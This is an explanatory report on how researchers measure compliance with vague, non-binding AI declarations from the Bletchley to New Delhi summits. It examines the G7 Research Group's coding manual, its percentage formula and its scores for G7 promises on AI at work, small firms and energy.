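# Measuring compliance with vague, non-binding AI declarations

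## What AI declarations promise and what compliance can mean

An AI declaration is a public text in which governments, companies or both state what they intend to do about artificial intelligence, without taking on a legal duty to do it. Governments and companies have signed such texts regularly since 2023, mostly at international summits in Bletchley Park, England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). To measure compliance, a researcher identifies each commitment, or separate promise of future action, and compares it with what the signatories later did. A court or treaty body can sometimes settle what a treaty requires, but nobody has that job for a declaration, and the wording is often so loose that the result depends on who makes the comparison.

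*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed at the first summit by 28 countries and the European Union, addresses the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In a typical sentence, they "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation", to bring in further countries, and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", partly through future AI safety summits.

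One can fairly conclude either that the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration kept their word or that they did not, because they fixed no amount of cooperation and no date, and left each government to judge when action was appropriate. In support of the first reading, governments met again in Seoul six months later, then in Paris and New Delhi, and New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. The second reading rests on the declaration's wording. To "intensify" cooperation on frontier risks is to do more of it than before, but the summits drifted towards other subjects. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi, and no later meeting in the series was called an "AI Safety Summit".

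### The main texts from 2023 to 2026

Three of the nine texts in the table below come from companies alone. Seven American firms made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Sixteen firms accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024, as the British government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). American, Canadian and Indian firms announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments in February 2026.

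Governments are the main signatories of the rest. Besides the summit declarations, leaders and ministers from twenty states and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published in September. Governments and companies signed the Paris Call in November, and its text appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The fourth column gives one typical operative verb, which states what the signatory will do.

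| Text | Date | Kind of signatory | Operative verb | Deadline or reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Companies | "commit to" | No deadline; public reports on major new models |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Governments | "resolve to" | None |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | Governments | "support" | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Companies | "undertake to" | Safety frameworks due before the Paris summit of February 2025 |
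| Paris statement | February 2025 | Governments and other organisations | "continue" | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Governments | "take note of" | None |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments | February 2026 | Companies | "publish" | Usage statistics due by the next summit; progress reports through an OECD framework |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Leaders and ministers | "call for" | None |
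| Paris Call | November 2026 | Governments and companies | "commit to" | No deadline; a promise to publish non-sensitive test findings |

None of the six texts signed by governments sets a date by which a signatory must act. The only two deadlines are in company texts, and both concern a publication. Anyone who scores the government texts therefore has to choose the date on which to assess compliance, and a government with a poor score can always reply that it is still working on the matter.

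It is especially hard to measure compliance with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, issued at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The signatories affirm six priorities, including wider access to AI, less market concentration and environmental sustainability. They then list three items meant to deliver on these priorities, but the items mostly concern things already done. Nine founding countries "have launched" a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. Participants have discussed AI and energy, and as a result they welcome an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also recognise the need to learn more about AI's effects on jobs, through a network of observatories.

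In the declaration's one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments from them, and write that they "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue work on transparency. These are among the plainest promises of future conduct in the document, but they only commit signatories to continue existing work, so a government that did the same in 2026 as in 2024 has kept them.

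Even counting the signatories takes some care. The International Institute for Sustainable Development counted 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, in *Paris Summit Launches Coalition for Sustainable AI*. The French presidency's press copy has 58 numbered lines for states, but Estonia fills two of them, so it lists only 57 states. The United States and the United Kingdom are not on the list.

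### Soft law and its three dimensions

All nine texts are soft law, meaning written norms and promises that people expect one another to follow but that are not legally binding. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and colleagues (2000), provides the usual framework for sorting such texts. It treats legal character as a matter of degree on three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule or promise legally binds those who accept it. Precision is how unambiguously the wording defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. A text can be high on one dimension and low on the others.

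Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, reports that one of the companies' New Delhi promises was to publish "statistical insights" from anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems. *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the next AI summit as the deadline, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027.

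The promise ranks lowest on obligation, since the firms made it voluntarily and no law backs it. Officials consider this dimension carefully. When EU member states prepared to endorse the Paris statement, the note to their ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), was labelled "Approval of an NBI", meaning a non-binding instrument. The EU had settled the text's legal status a week before the summit opened.

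The promise is more precise than most, with named firms, a kind of product and a rough date. But "insights" could mean a large dataset broken down by country and occupation, or a single chart in a blog post, and neither account of the pledge rules out the chart.

There is almost no delegation, because nobody has authority to rule that a firm broke its commitments. The Asia Group expects the firms to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which grew out of a G7 initiative. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes it as a voluntary structure in which organisations disclose their own governance and risk management practices. In March 2026 the OECD announced that it was revising its reporting form, so the firms may report on a different template from the one in use when they signed.

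Precision matters more than obligation when measuring compliance. A researcher can score a voluntary promise to publish a named document by a named day more easily than a treaty duty to take "appropriate measures". Because the declarations don't delegate scoring to anyone, the scorers are mostly academics, non-profits and journalists who appoint themselves and write their own rules.

### Implementation, compliance and effectiveness

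People who ask whether a signatory kept a promise may be asking about implementation, compliance or effectiveness. Implementation is putting the promise into practice. For the usage-data pledge, a firm would assign analysts, build a process for removing personal information and get legal approval for the release. Compliance is a match between conduct and what the promise requires, which here means publishing the statistics by the Geneva summit. Effectiveness is how far the promise changes behaviour in the direction its makers wanted. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who announced the pledge, said its purpose was better evidence for policy on jobs and skills, so the pledge is effective if governments gain evidence they would otherwise have lacked and use it.

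A firm can comply in one sense and not in another. It may do all the preparatory work and miss the date, or publish late and still give labour ministries the best data they have. It may also comply without doing anything new. Anthropic had been publishing an Economic Index, drawn from anonymised conversations with its Claude models, since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of how people use ChatGPT that September. Both companies could have pointed to qualifying work on the day they signed. If they just continue that work, they will comply fully without the pledge having changed what they do.

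A related set of terms, output, outcome and impact, classifies results by how directly they follow from the signatory's own actions. If the pledge is to publish statistics on AI use, the output is the published statistics. The outcome is a resulting change in behaviour, such as a ministry redesigning a training scheme because the figures show which tasks people now hand to AI. The impact is the effect on the underlying problem, such as displaced workers finding new jobs sooner. Each is harder to observe than the one before, and harder to attribute to the pledge, because the ministry has other data and employment changes for many reasons.

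Most scoring stops at the output for that reason, and it often becomes activity scoring, in which the scorer counts meetings, institutions, funding or documents as compliance without checking whether behaviour changed. This is reasonable for the usage-data pledge, because the firms promised a publication. It is much less reasonable for the Bletchley sentence, in which the governments promised, where appropriate, to act on risks. A scorer who accepts another summit as proof of compliance is testing an easier promise than the one the governments made.

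### Why negotiators choose vague words

The most common reason for vague wording is that it makes a declaration easier to sign. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi has 87 states among its endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. These five would probably not all accept a demanding commitment on AI, and the declaration does not contain one. The signatories "take note of" something six times, such as a charter on access to AI resources or a playbook on workforce training, and they describe nearly every initiative as voluntary. The Asia Group says the non-binding form lowered the barriers to joining.

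Uncertainty is a second reason for vague wording. The governments at Bletchley wrote that the capabilities behind the risks "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". A government that cannot foresee what models will do in two years has good grounds not to specify its response, because a precise rule might address the wrong danger. The declaration also uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and some of these uses leave room for differences between national legal systems as well as for unforeseen developments.

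Declarations can also be vague because signatories want to avoid being held to anything. In the Paris Call of November 2026, developers promise to support outside evaluation of their models where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with existing practices. A company that changes nothing could plausibly claim to have kept that promise. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA judged the text to lack teeth.

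Outsiders can rarely tell the motive from the wording alone, since "as appropriate" is consistent with all of them. Missing dates are better evidence. A government may not say how it would act on a risk because it doesn't know what future models will be like, but that doesn't explain why it can't name a month for publishing a report. The companies at Seoul faced the same uncertainty and still accepted a date for publishing theirs. When a text lacks even procedural deadlines, the more likely explanations are that it needed signatures or that signatories wanted a way out.

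### The case for soft law and the case against

Supporters of soft law argue that without a weak text there would usually be none. Treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, and states that fear being bound stay out. A declaration can bring in rival states within months, is easy to revise, and can include companies, which cannot sign treaties. In the press release *Historic first*, Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and technology at the University of Toronto, praised the Seoul commitments for leaving room to change as the field evolves. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the AI company xAI, saw them as a foundation for domestic regulation. On this view, a soft promise is a first step, and critics can cite it to those who signed it.

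These were forecasts, made on signing day in a release from one of the two host governments. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the same release but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

Opponents argue that leaders and executives get publicity when they sign, while the burden of keeping the promise comes later and nobody can enforce it. A voluntary text may also take pressure off legislators, who can say that industry is already dealing with the problem. Wide membership is also a poor guide to agreement. According to The Asia Group, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI in an address at the New Delhi summit, yet the United States endorsed the declaration. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of states roughly tripled, while the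 typical verb in the declarations changed from "resolve" to "take note of".

Much of this dispute is empirical. The supporters have a strong case if signatories change what they do or if legislators later turn the promises into law, and the opponents have one if signatories mostly relabel what they were already doing. A compliance score can inform the dispute only if its rules distinguish between these situations.

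### Four decisions behind every score

Anyone measuring compliance has to decide what counts as a commitment. In the AI Action Summit statement, a strict coder (the person who applies the scoring rules) might accept only future actions by the signatories and would find about five: addressing risks to information integrity, continuing work on transparency, starting a UN global dialogue on AI governance, starting a UN scientific panel, and aligning existing governance efforts. A generous coder who also counted the six priorities and the network of job observatories would find a dozen. Working from summaries makes the count less reliable. The Asia Group describes the New Delhi charter as "committing nations to expand affordable access" to AI resources, but the governments only took note of the charter, which is voluntary and non-binding. A coder who relied on the summary would score 87 states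 on a promise that none of them made in the declaration.

The threshold is the least that a signatory must do to pass. If the commitment is to "keep addressing" a risk, a coder might accept one speech or require a funded programme. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that scores summit promises, writes a separate guideline for each commitment, but the vaguer the verb, the more the threshold depends on the judgment of whoever writes the guideline.

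A compliance score can also depend heavily on what evidence the scorer accepts. Some scorers accept a signatory's own account, others require a public document, and a few look for independent confirmation. Each also needs a rule for cases where there is no evidence either way, since the company may have done nothing or done the work in private. The scorer can count such a case as a failure, give it partial credit or exclude it from the total.

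Finally, measuring compliance requires a baseline of what the signatory was already doing, or would have done without the declaration. Suppose ten firms signed the usage-data pledge. By the due date, six have published the same sort of statistics as before they signed, two have published for the first time, and there is no evidence for the other two. The compliance rate for these firms depends on the counting rule. Counting any publication as compliance and missing evidence as failure gives 80 percent. Excluding the two firms without evidence raises the rate to 100 percent. Counting only new behaviour, with all ten firms in the total, gives 20 percent.

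The baseline is harder to establish for governments because they repeat their promises from one forum to the next. UN member states agreed to create the UN dialogue and the scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Five months later, the signatories in Paris reaffirmed their commitment to start both, and the General Assembly set them up in August 2025. A scorer could count this as a success for the Paris statement, even though the commitment predates it.

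## How the G7 Research Group turns summit language into scores

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored how well G7 leaders keep their summit promises every year since the Lyon summit of 1996. The G7 brings together seven large democracies and the European Union. Sister groups have scored the G20, a wider club of major economies, since 2008 and the BRICS group of emerging powers since 2009. Scholars, students and volunteers do the work under John Kirton's direction. Summit communiqués are soft law, like the AI declarations, and often just as vague, so the group faced most of the same measurement problems long before anyone tried to score AI promises.

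All three groups follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a codebook (the written rules for coders) from the university's Trinity College. The version of 21 May 2026 is 81 pages long and still a working document. Over the years, Kirton and colleagues have added rules marked with dates, some of which contradict older passages, so analysts have to choose which to follow. A number of dictionary entries are still blank.

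### What counts as a commitment

A passage must meet five criteria to count as a commitment. One is that it must be discrete, so that coders can score it separately from the text around it. A pledge to cut energy imports through conservation and through alternative energy sources counts as two commitments because it names two instruments. Coders usually don't split a list that follows the word "including", so a 2016 promise to tackle terrorist financing counts as one commitment although it names seven sources of money.

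The passage must also be precise enough to measure. "Peace" and "prosperity" are too general on their own, while "growth" passes because economists measure it by gross domestic product (GDP). The passage must concern the future, which rules out praise for past work. A promise to continue something qualifies, on the assumption that promises lapse unless leaders repeat them. The passage must also commit the members themselves, so "Developing countries should" fails. "NATO should" passes in a G7 text, because G7 members largely determine what NATO does, but fails in a BRICS text.

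The remaining criterion is that the passage must bind members politically, which coders judge mostly by the verb. They use one set of lists to decide whether a passage is a commitment and another to grade how strongly it binds. The table gives the main entries.

| List | Verbs |
|---|---|
| Always a commitment | commit, agree, endorse, pledge, promise, seek, reaffirm commitment, continue to, will, intend to, must, need to |
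| Sometimes a commitment | encourage, promote, support, stand ready to, ought to, should |
| Never a commitment | welcome, urge, call on (with exceptions), discussed, look forward to, emphasize, recognize the importance, advocate, note, condemn |
| High-binding (September 2020) | will, commit, are committed to, are determined to ensure, will promote, will support, affirm |
| High-binding (March 2026) | promote, adopt, implement, build, take actions, enhance, align, dismantle |
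| Low-binding (September 2020) | agree, reiterate, reaffirm, remain collectively committed, stand ready, support, help, recognize |
| Low-binding (March 2026) | remain committed, reaffirm, continue, sustain, support, explore all options, consider, monitor, assess, reflect on, attend a meeting |

Several operative verbs from the AI declarations might not count as commitments under the G7 Research Group's rules. "Take note of", the typical verb of the New Delhi Declaration, would not count, and "call for" usually wouldn't either. "Support", from Seoul, would depend on the context. "Resolve to", from Bletchley, is on none of the group's lists and its dictionary entry is blank, though a coder would probably treat it like "are determined to".

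The lists also change over time. An earlier edition, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020), counted "must" and "need to" as only sometimes enough for a commitment and did not yet exclude "note". Anyone comparing the number of commitments from year to year therefore needs to know which edition the coders used.

### Soft verbs and conflicting rules

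The words most typical of soft promises are treated unevenly. "Consider", for example, is on none of the lists that define a commitment and has no dictionary entry. Kirton mentions it only in the March 2026 passage, which grades promises to consider, monitor or assess something as low-binding. A coder can infer that "consider" may form a commitment, but has no rule for how much considering is enough to comply.

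The dictionary defines "cooperation" as "the action or process of working together to the same end", which covers both a single phone call and a joint laboratory. "Support" counts as a commitment when leaders support an institution's work, efforts or reforms, but not when they support its principles or role. The dictionary equates "support" with aid, assistance or backing, which leaves unclear whether a statement of backing is enough.

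The treatment of "encourage" is confusing. The G7 Research Group gives "We strongly encourage closer cooperation between the IMF and World Bank" as an example of a commitment, yet the dictionary describes "encourage" as a soft commitment that involves no concrete action. Read literally, that description would let a member comply by doing nothing, but the general scoring rule gives the lowest score for no progress.

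"Work towards" has the clearest threshold of the five, although it sounds as vague as the others. Members must take diplomatic action, such as drafting proposals, offering new ideas or encouraging new initiatives. Merely going along with the consensus does not qualify.

Other verbs change rank from list to list. "Agree" always counts as a commitment, but it is low-binding in the September 2020 list and "seems moderate" in a note beside its Oxford definition. "Promote" counts as a commitment only sometimes, yet it is high-binding in 2026. Coders may accept "should", but perhaps not in a passive sentence, although the group's own example of a "should" commitment is passive. When a sentence has two verbs, coders can base its rank on the first verb, the strongest verb, an average or the context.

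The conflict over repeated promises matters most for AI declarations, which contain many of them. Under the dictionary's definitions, "remain committed" and "reaffirm" require new efforts, and "continue to provide" requires new actions in addition to existing ones. Under the passages on binding strength, such wording adds nothing to the earlier promise. A government that only kept an old programme running would therefore comply under those passages but not under the dictionary.

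### From conduct to a percentage

For each commitment, an analyst gives every member +1 for full or nearly full compliance, −1 for complete or nearly complete failure, and 0 for a "work in progress". Members also get 0 for an "inability to commit", which means something outside the executive branch, such as a constitutional limit, impeded compliance.

The boundaries between these scores depend on each commitment's guideline. The Global Governance Program calls these guidelines the most controversial and most important part of an analyst's instructions. At Toronto in 2010, for example, G20 leaders agreed to speed up measures on the transparency and oversight of hedge funds, credit rating agencies and derivatives. A country with no new measures got −1, one with "few new policies" got 0, and one with new policies that were internationally consistent got +1. The analyst had to decide how many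 policies counted as "few". Analysts also weigh a member's actions as a whole instead of adding up points. Team leaders and outside stakeholders can comment on the results, but the manual has no procedure for measuring coder agreement, or how often two analysts working separately give the same score.

The group then averages the scores and often converts the average for public release:

percentage = (score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

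In the manual's example, seven of nine members comply fully, one partly and one not at all. The average is (7 + 0 − 1) ÷ 9 = 0.67, which converts to 83.5 percent, although only 78 percent of the members complied fully.

The formula converts a score of 0, which means partial compliance, into 50 percent. A commitment therefore gets 50 percent if every member complies partly and none fully, or if half of the members comply fully and the other half do nothing. The South African news site Daily Maverick (2022) reported that South Africa had the lowest compliance in the G20, at 50 percent. The article explained the scale, but the number alone could describe a government that finished half of its tasks or one that finished none.

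The conversion to percentages also obscures where failure begins. The group counts any average above 0 as at least some compliance, and 0 becomes 50 percent after conversion. A result of 33.5 percent therefore comes from a negative score, even though it looks like a third of the way to success.

The difference between average and full compliance is large. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* (Kirton and Rapson, 2020) put average G20 compliance at 71 percent. *AI for global governance* (Rapson and Kirton, 2024) reported that members had fully met 54 percent of G20 commitments and 62 percent of G7 commitments. The periods differ somewhat, but if the G20 average held for both, about 34 percent of the G20 scores were partial and 12 percent were failures.

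### Rules that raise or lower the score

The group scores only some of each summit's commitments. It selected 20 of the 107 from the 2020 Riyadh summit, according to the G20 Research Group's *G20 2020 Riyadh Interim Compliance Report*, and 20 of the 150 from the G7's 2025 summit at Kananaskis in Canada. Selectors choose deliberately rather than at random, looking first for importance and a balance of subjects. They can then favour commitments that members can meet within a year, that have plenty of available information, or that already have a scoring guideline. These secondary criteria make the work feasible, but they probably also favour commitments that produce visible government activity.

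The scoring period runs from one summit to the next, usually about a year, so a promise that takes several years to fulfil can get a poor score while it is still on course. For distant targets, analysts work out a yearly share, so a promise made in 2020 to mobilise $100 billion by 2025 becomes $20 billion a year. But elsewhere in the manual, the group tells analysts to expect steady percentage growth in multi-year funding instead of using a simple linear model. A budget that starts small and rises quickly could pass under percentage growth but fail under equal shares.

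The manual gives conflicting instructions for dividing a joint pledge among the members. In one passage, analysts are to use GDP unless the commitment specifies otherwise, but in another the preferred measure is government revenue. On the manual's 2007 figures, the United States' share of a G8 pledge would have been 45.6 percent by GDP and 26.2 percent by revenue.

Action before the summit generally earns no credit, except on yes-or-no tasks that a member has already completed. If leaders promise to ratify a treaty, a member that has already ratified it gets +1 as long as it does not withdraw. Kirton reasons that the member could have retreated and chose not to. Under a related rule, members also get credit for multi-year budgets announced shortly before a summit. This is a sensible way to establish whether a member's conduct matches the promise, but the score does not account for where each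 member started, so a government that ratified the treaty ten years ago gets the same +1 as one that ratified it because of the summit.

The G7 Research Group does not require analysts to show that the summit caused a government's action. It asks for conscious new or altered effort, but allows that a government that fulfils a promise by chance could still count as complying. Evidence of a causal link gives an action more weight, but the group warns that nobody can credit the summit alone without tracing in detail how the government made its decision.

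The Global Governance Program gives two incompatible instructions for handling missing evidence. In the chapter on compliance, a member gets −1 if the analyst has exhausted every source and found nothing. In the report template and the guide to online sources, the analyst enters "N/A" and leaves the member out of the average. If six of the G7's eight members (counting the EU) comply fully and there is no evidence for the other two, the −1 rule gives an average of 0.5, or 75 percent, while leaving the two members out gives 100 percent.

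Analysts prioritise government press releases and rely on online sources, so governments that publicise their work have an advantage. The G7 Research Group concedes that incomplete information probably lowers a member's score. It invites corrections, and the G20 Research Group says it can recalibrate scores if new material appears.

### From a speech to a prosecution

In April 2020 Kirton added a ladder of domestic actions that count towards compliance, from the shallowest to the deepest:

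1. an official, minister or leader refers to the commitment or its subject
2. the government makes a named official responsible for it
3. the leader, a minister or an official attends a relevant meeting
4. the government allocates money
5. it assigns staff or creates an office
6. it starts or expands a programme
7. it changes regulations, laws or the constitution
8. it changes the make-up of the cabinet
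9. it enforces the policy, for instance through fines or prison sentences

A parallel list of international actions starts with sharing information and goes on to treaties, work in international organisations, financial support, border measures and military action.

Only attendance at the next summit has fixed scores: +1 if the leader goes, 0 if the leader sends a deputy, and −1 if the leader sends a lower official or nobody. For every other commitment, its own guideline determines what a member has to do to earn each score. If leaders promise to cooperate on a risk, the manual would allow a guideline that gives full marks for a meeting and a new office, which would be activity scoring, or one that requires a change in regulation.

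The group calls everything on the ladder first-order compliance, meaning action by governments. Second-order compliance is spontaneous action by companies, charities and others outside government. Third-order compliance concerns whether these actions help or harm the results leaders wanted. Fourth-order compliance concerns whether keeping one promise helps or hinders another, for instance whether development programmes also create jobs. The annual scores rest mainly on first-order compliance, so a member can earn +1 even if the problem it promised to address gets worse.

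The group has taken a crude step towards measuring impact. For the G20's emergency summit on Covid-19 in March 2020, it estimated each member's potential impact by multiplying its compliance by the size of its economy. By this measure, the United States, with 59 percent compliance, had more than two and a half times the potential impact of Japan, with 91 percent. That result mostly reflects the size of the American economy and does not show what either country's actions achieved.

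### Does a stronger verb improve compliance?

If wording affects whether governments keep a promise, negotiators have an easy way to improve compliance. Kirton and Rapson tested this on 5,407 scores of G20 members' compliance with 277 commitments from 2008 to 2018. They graded the language of each commitment as high- or low-binding and ran a regression with seven other features of commitments and summits, controlling for GDP and year. Compliance was 12.33 percent higher for commitments with high-binding language. It was 4.4 percent higher when ministers had met on the same subject, and 15.12 percent lower when the commitment contained a specific date. The group's manual presents the verb as the strongest predictor in this study, although the date had a larger effect.

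Kirton and Rapson found that commitments with weak verbs received lower scores. The way the group codes commitments could have produced this result, although the most obvious bias would work in the opposite direction, since a promise to "support" something should be easier to keep than a promise to "adopt" it. But a vague promise may leave the analyst unsure what to search for, and under the −1 rule, finding no evidence lowers the score.

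Verb grading is also flexible. Kirton and Rapson treated "urge" as low-binding, although under the manual it cannot form a commitment at all. In an appendix, the Global Governance Program applies the grades to 29 G20 climate commitments and prints each grade next to the compliance score. Unless the coders worked from a separate list, they could see the compliance score while they chose the grade.

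The 13 high-binding commitments in that appendix average 80.6 percent and the 16 low-binding ones 61.4 percent, a gap of about 19 points. Three of the high-binding entries share the words "our actions will support" and differ only in what the actions will support. Grading them by "support" instead of "will" cuts the gap to 13 points. Alternatively, grading "agree" and the repeated commitments as high, in line with the group's simplest rule for replicating the study, cuts it to 17 points. A gap remains after either change, so the choice of verb list does not seem to explain the result, at least in this small sample.

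A more plausible explanation is that governments use strong verbs for things they already intend to do. The regression does not measure intentions, so it cannot separate this explanation from an effect of the wording. It also does not control for the subject of the commitment, although average compliance ranged from 80 percent on macroeconomic policy to 67 percent on trade and development. The statistical significance may also be overstated. Each commitment has the same wording for all members, so the 5,407 scores cover only 277 separate wordings, and Kirton and Rapson report no adjustment for this.

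They warn against concluding that the effects are definitely causal, and their model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in compliance. They also point out that a score of 0, which they treated as 50 percent compliance, could represent a much higher level.

Rapson and Kirton's later paper, which uses data up to 2021, gives mixed support. They found that high-binding language went with a 37 percent higher probability of compliance in the G20, but they did not report it among the features that raised compliance in the G7. If strong wording changed what governments do, we would expect the effect in both groups. A better test would have analysts score each government's conduct without seeing the commitment's verb.

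The finding on dates is a reason for caution when comparing compliance with AI declarations. Kirton and Rapson think that a date makes compliance harder, but it also makes failure easier to see. The companies that accepted a deadline at Seoul could score worse than governments that accepted none, even if the companies did more.

### Criticism from outside

In *The G20 and Global Governance*, Kirchner (2016) called the group's data comprehensive and relatively independent, but noted that compliance is partly a matter of interpretation. Kirchner compared average G20 scores for 2008 to 2013 with the Heritage Foundation's index of economic freedom, used as a proxy for the quality of domestic policy and institutions. Countries with a higher index in 2008 complied more in the following years, but compliance did not predict how the index changed by 2015. Kirchner concluded that international cooperation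 is a symptom of domestic policy, not a cause of it.

This is weak evidence that G20 promises change nothing, because the sample is small and economic freedom is an odd measure for promises on climate or health. But we would expect this pattern if countries earn high scores partly for policies they already had.

Kirchner's trade example is harder to dismiss. In November 2008, G20 leaders promised not to introduce new trade barriers. Kirchner cites the monitoring project Global Trade Alert, which found that G20 members were responsible for more than half of the thousands of protectionist measures introduced worldwide after that. Kirton and Rapson give G20 trade commitments an average score of 67 percent, though that average covers many commitments besides this one.

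Kirchner also cites an earlier study by George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, which found that G7 members had kept about a third of their economic promises from 1975 to 1989. The Toronto group built on their method, and its average for the 21 commitments it assessed from the 1996 summit is 72 percent. The mix of promises and the scoring rules changed between the two assessments, so the figures don't establish a trend, although governments may have become more reliable.

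The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Commentary on the report "Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation"* argues that a casual reader may assume it is good for governments to carry out their G20 commitments, when the scorers only checked whether they did. The commentary is about a different scoring exercise, but the objection also applies to the G7 Research Group's scores. The group accepts this limit. It scores what governments do against the text of the promise, not against what the problem requires, and it allows that a government may be wise to break a promise if conditions have changed or new knowledge has emerged. It also warns that precise promises with short deadlines may lead governments to do just enough to meet the wording.

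## What the G7 and G20 scores say about AI promises

The G7 Research Group has scored only a handful of the promises leaders have made about AI. In *G7 France*, a volume the group produced for the 2026 summit at Évian, Scott counts 33 technology commitments from the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, and 70 from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Scott's percentages imply that about 28 of the Apulia commitments and 47 of the Kananaskis ones concerned AI. Of these, the group scored one from Apulia and two from Kananaskis.

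All three AI promises got high scores, but so did most G7 promises in those years. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average compliance of 80 percent for Kananaskis. The average was 92 percent for Apulia, 96 percent for Hiroshima in 2023, and 90 percent for each of the two summits before that. The AI promise from Apulia scored 94 percent and the two from Kananaskis scored 88 percent each, so members kept their AI promises about as well as their other promises in 2024 and somewhat better in 2025.

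### AI at work: the Apulia promise

In Apulia, G7 leaders promised to "work to ensure" that AI makes work more inclusive and gives people equal employment opportunities. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave seven of the eight members +1 and France 0. The average is 0.88 (7 ÷ 8), which converts to 94 percent.

A member needed at least four "strong actions", at home or abroad, for full compliance. The examples include:

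- working with companies to develop AI-based opportunities, or supporting job openings in AI
- cooperating with universities to prepare the future workforce
- funding research on how AI will change work
- teaching AI skills to marginalised or rural groups, or to schoolchildren
- setting up retraining programmes
- regulating AI development to protect workers
- leading international initiatives or summits on AI and work

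Attending meetings, consulting labour organisations and voicing support counted as weak actions. A member with one to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones, scored 0. A member scored −1 if it did less than that, acted against the commitment, or promoted AI in the workplace without doing anything to make it inclusive.

Members could not earn full marks under these rules with speeches alone. But every example of a strong action is something a government starts, funds or organises, and no member had to show that opportunities had become more equal.

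Canada's entry has 27 dated items. Some relate to who can find work in AI, such as a telecommunications project with Ericsson that was meant to create 1,200 student placements and 190 jobs. Others have little to do with the promise, such as a grant of over CAD 7 million to six Ottawa-area technology companies for products including drone-based avalanche monitoring. The first item is a meeting of labour ministers two days after the scoring period began, which officials had almost certainly arranged before the summit.

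France got 0 because the analyst judged that it had taken only a few strong actions and had neither committed significant money nor reformed its laws. The guideline does not require money or legal reform. France had hosted an international AI summit with the future of work as one of its themes, announced AI training for staff at the economy ministry, and put €400,000 into an industrial AI workshop expected to create about 30 jobs. A national research institute had also signed a partnership with the University of Lorraine meant to develop AI skills. All four resemble examples on the list of strong actions.

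Germany got +1 on similar evidence. It had co-hosted a conference with the OECD on AI and the labour market, and federal and state governments had invested €8.3 million in a centre that helps medium-sized companies use AI. The entry also includes the EU's AI Act, which applies in France too. The analysts did not mark which of the German or French actions were strong, so readers cannot check the difference between the two scores by counting strong actions.

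The American score of +1 is harder to defend. Under the guideline, cancelling strong actions can count as acting against the commitment, which scores −1. In January 2025 the new administration repealed President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and in April it rescinded a memorandum on how federal agencies manage AI risks. The analyst acknowledged that the United States had begun to repeal earlier measures, but decided that this did not reverse policies on inclusion. Most of the actions behind the +1 date from Biden's term. Of the four that came later, only an order on AI education clearly points towards inclusion.

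The British entry also wrongly lists the UK among the governments that issued the Paris statement of February 2025, which the UK did not sign. The error probably didn't affect the score, because the entry has many other items, but it shows how easily a new declaration can be counted as evidence that a government complied with an earlier one.

None of the Canadian, French, German or American entries contains evidence that work became more inclusive. Their job numbers are forecasts that don't show who would get the jobs. Better evidence would include the share of women or rural workers in AI training before and after the summit.

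The G7 Research Group could fairly reply that leaders promised only to "work to ensure" this result, and that labour statistics rarely show a policy's effect within a year. On that reading, the 94 percent measures effort, but it still depends heavily on how individual countries are scored. It would have been 81 percent if the analysts had given the United States −1, or 100 percent if they had instead given France +1.

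### AI for small firms and in energy systems

At Kananaskis in June 2025, G7 leaders promised to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI, including support for access to computing power. They also promised to "adopt AI to help build secure, resilient, and affordable energy systems", but set no amount or date for either promise.

Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave six members +1 and two members 0 on each promise, for an average of 0.75, or 88 percent. Japan scored 0 on both promises, the United States on small firms, and the United Kingdom on energy. In *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report*, Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) put compliance at the end of December 2025 lower, at 75 percent for small firms and 81 percent for energy. France then moved from 0 to +1 on both promises, and Germany did so on small firms.

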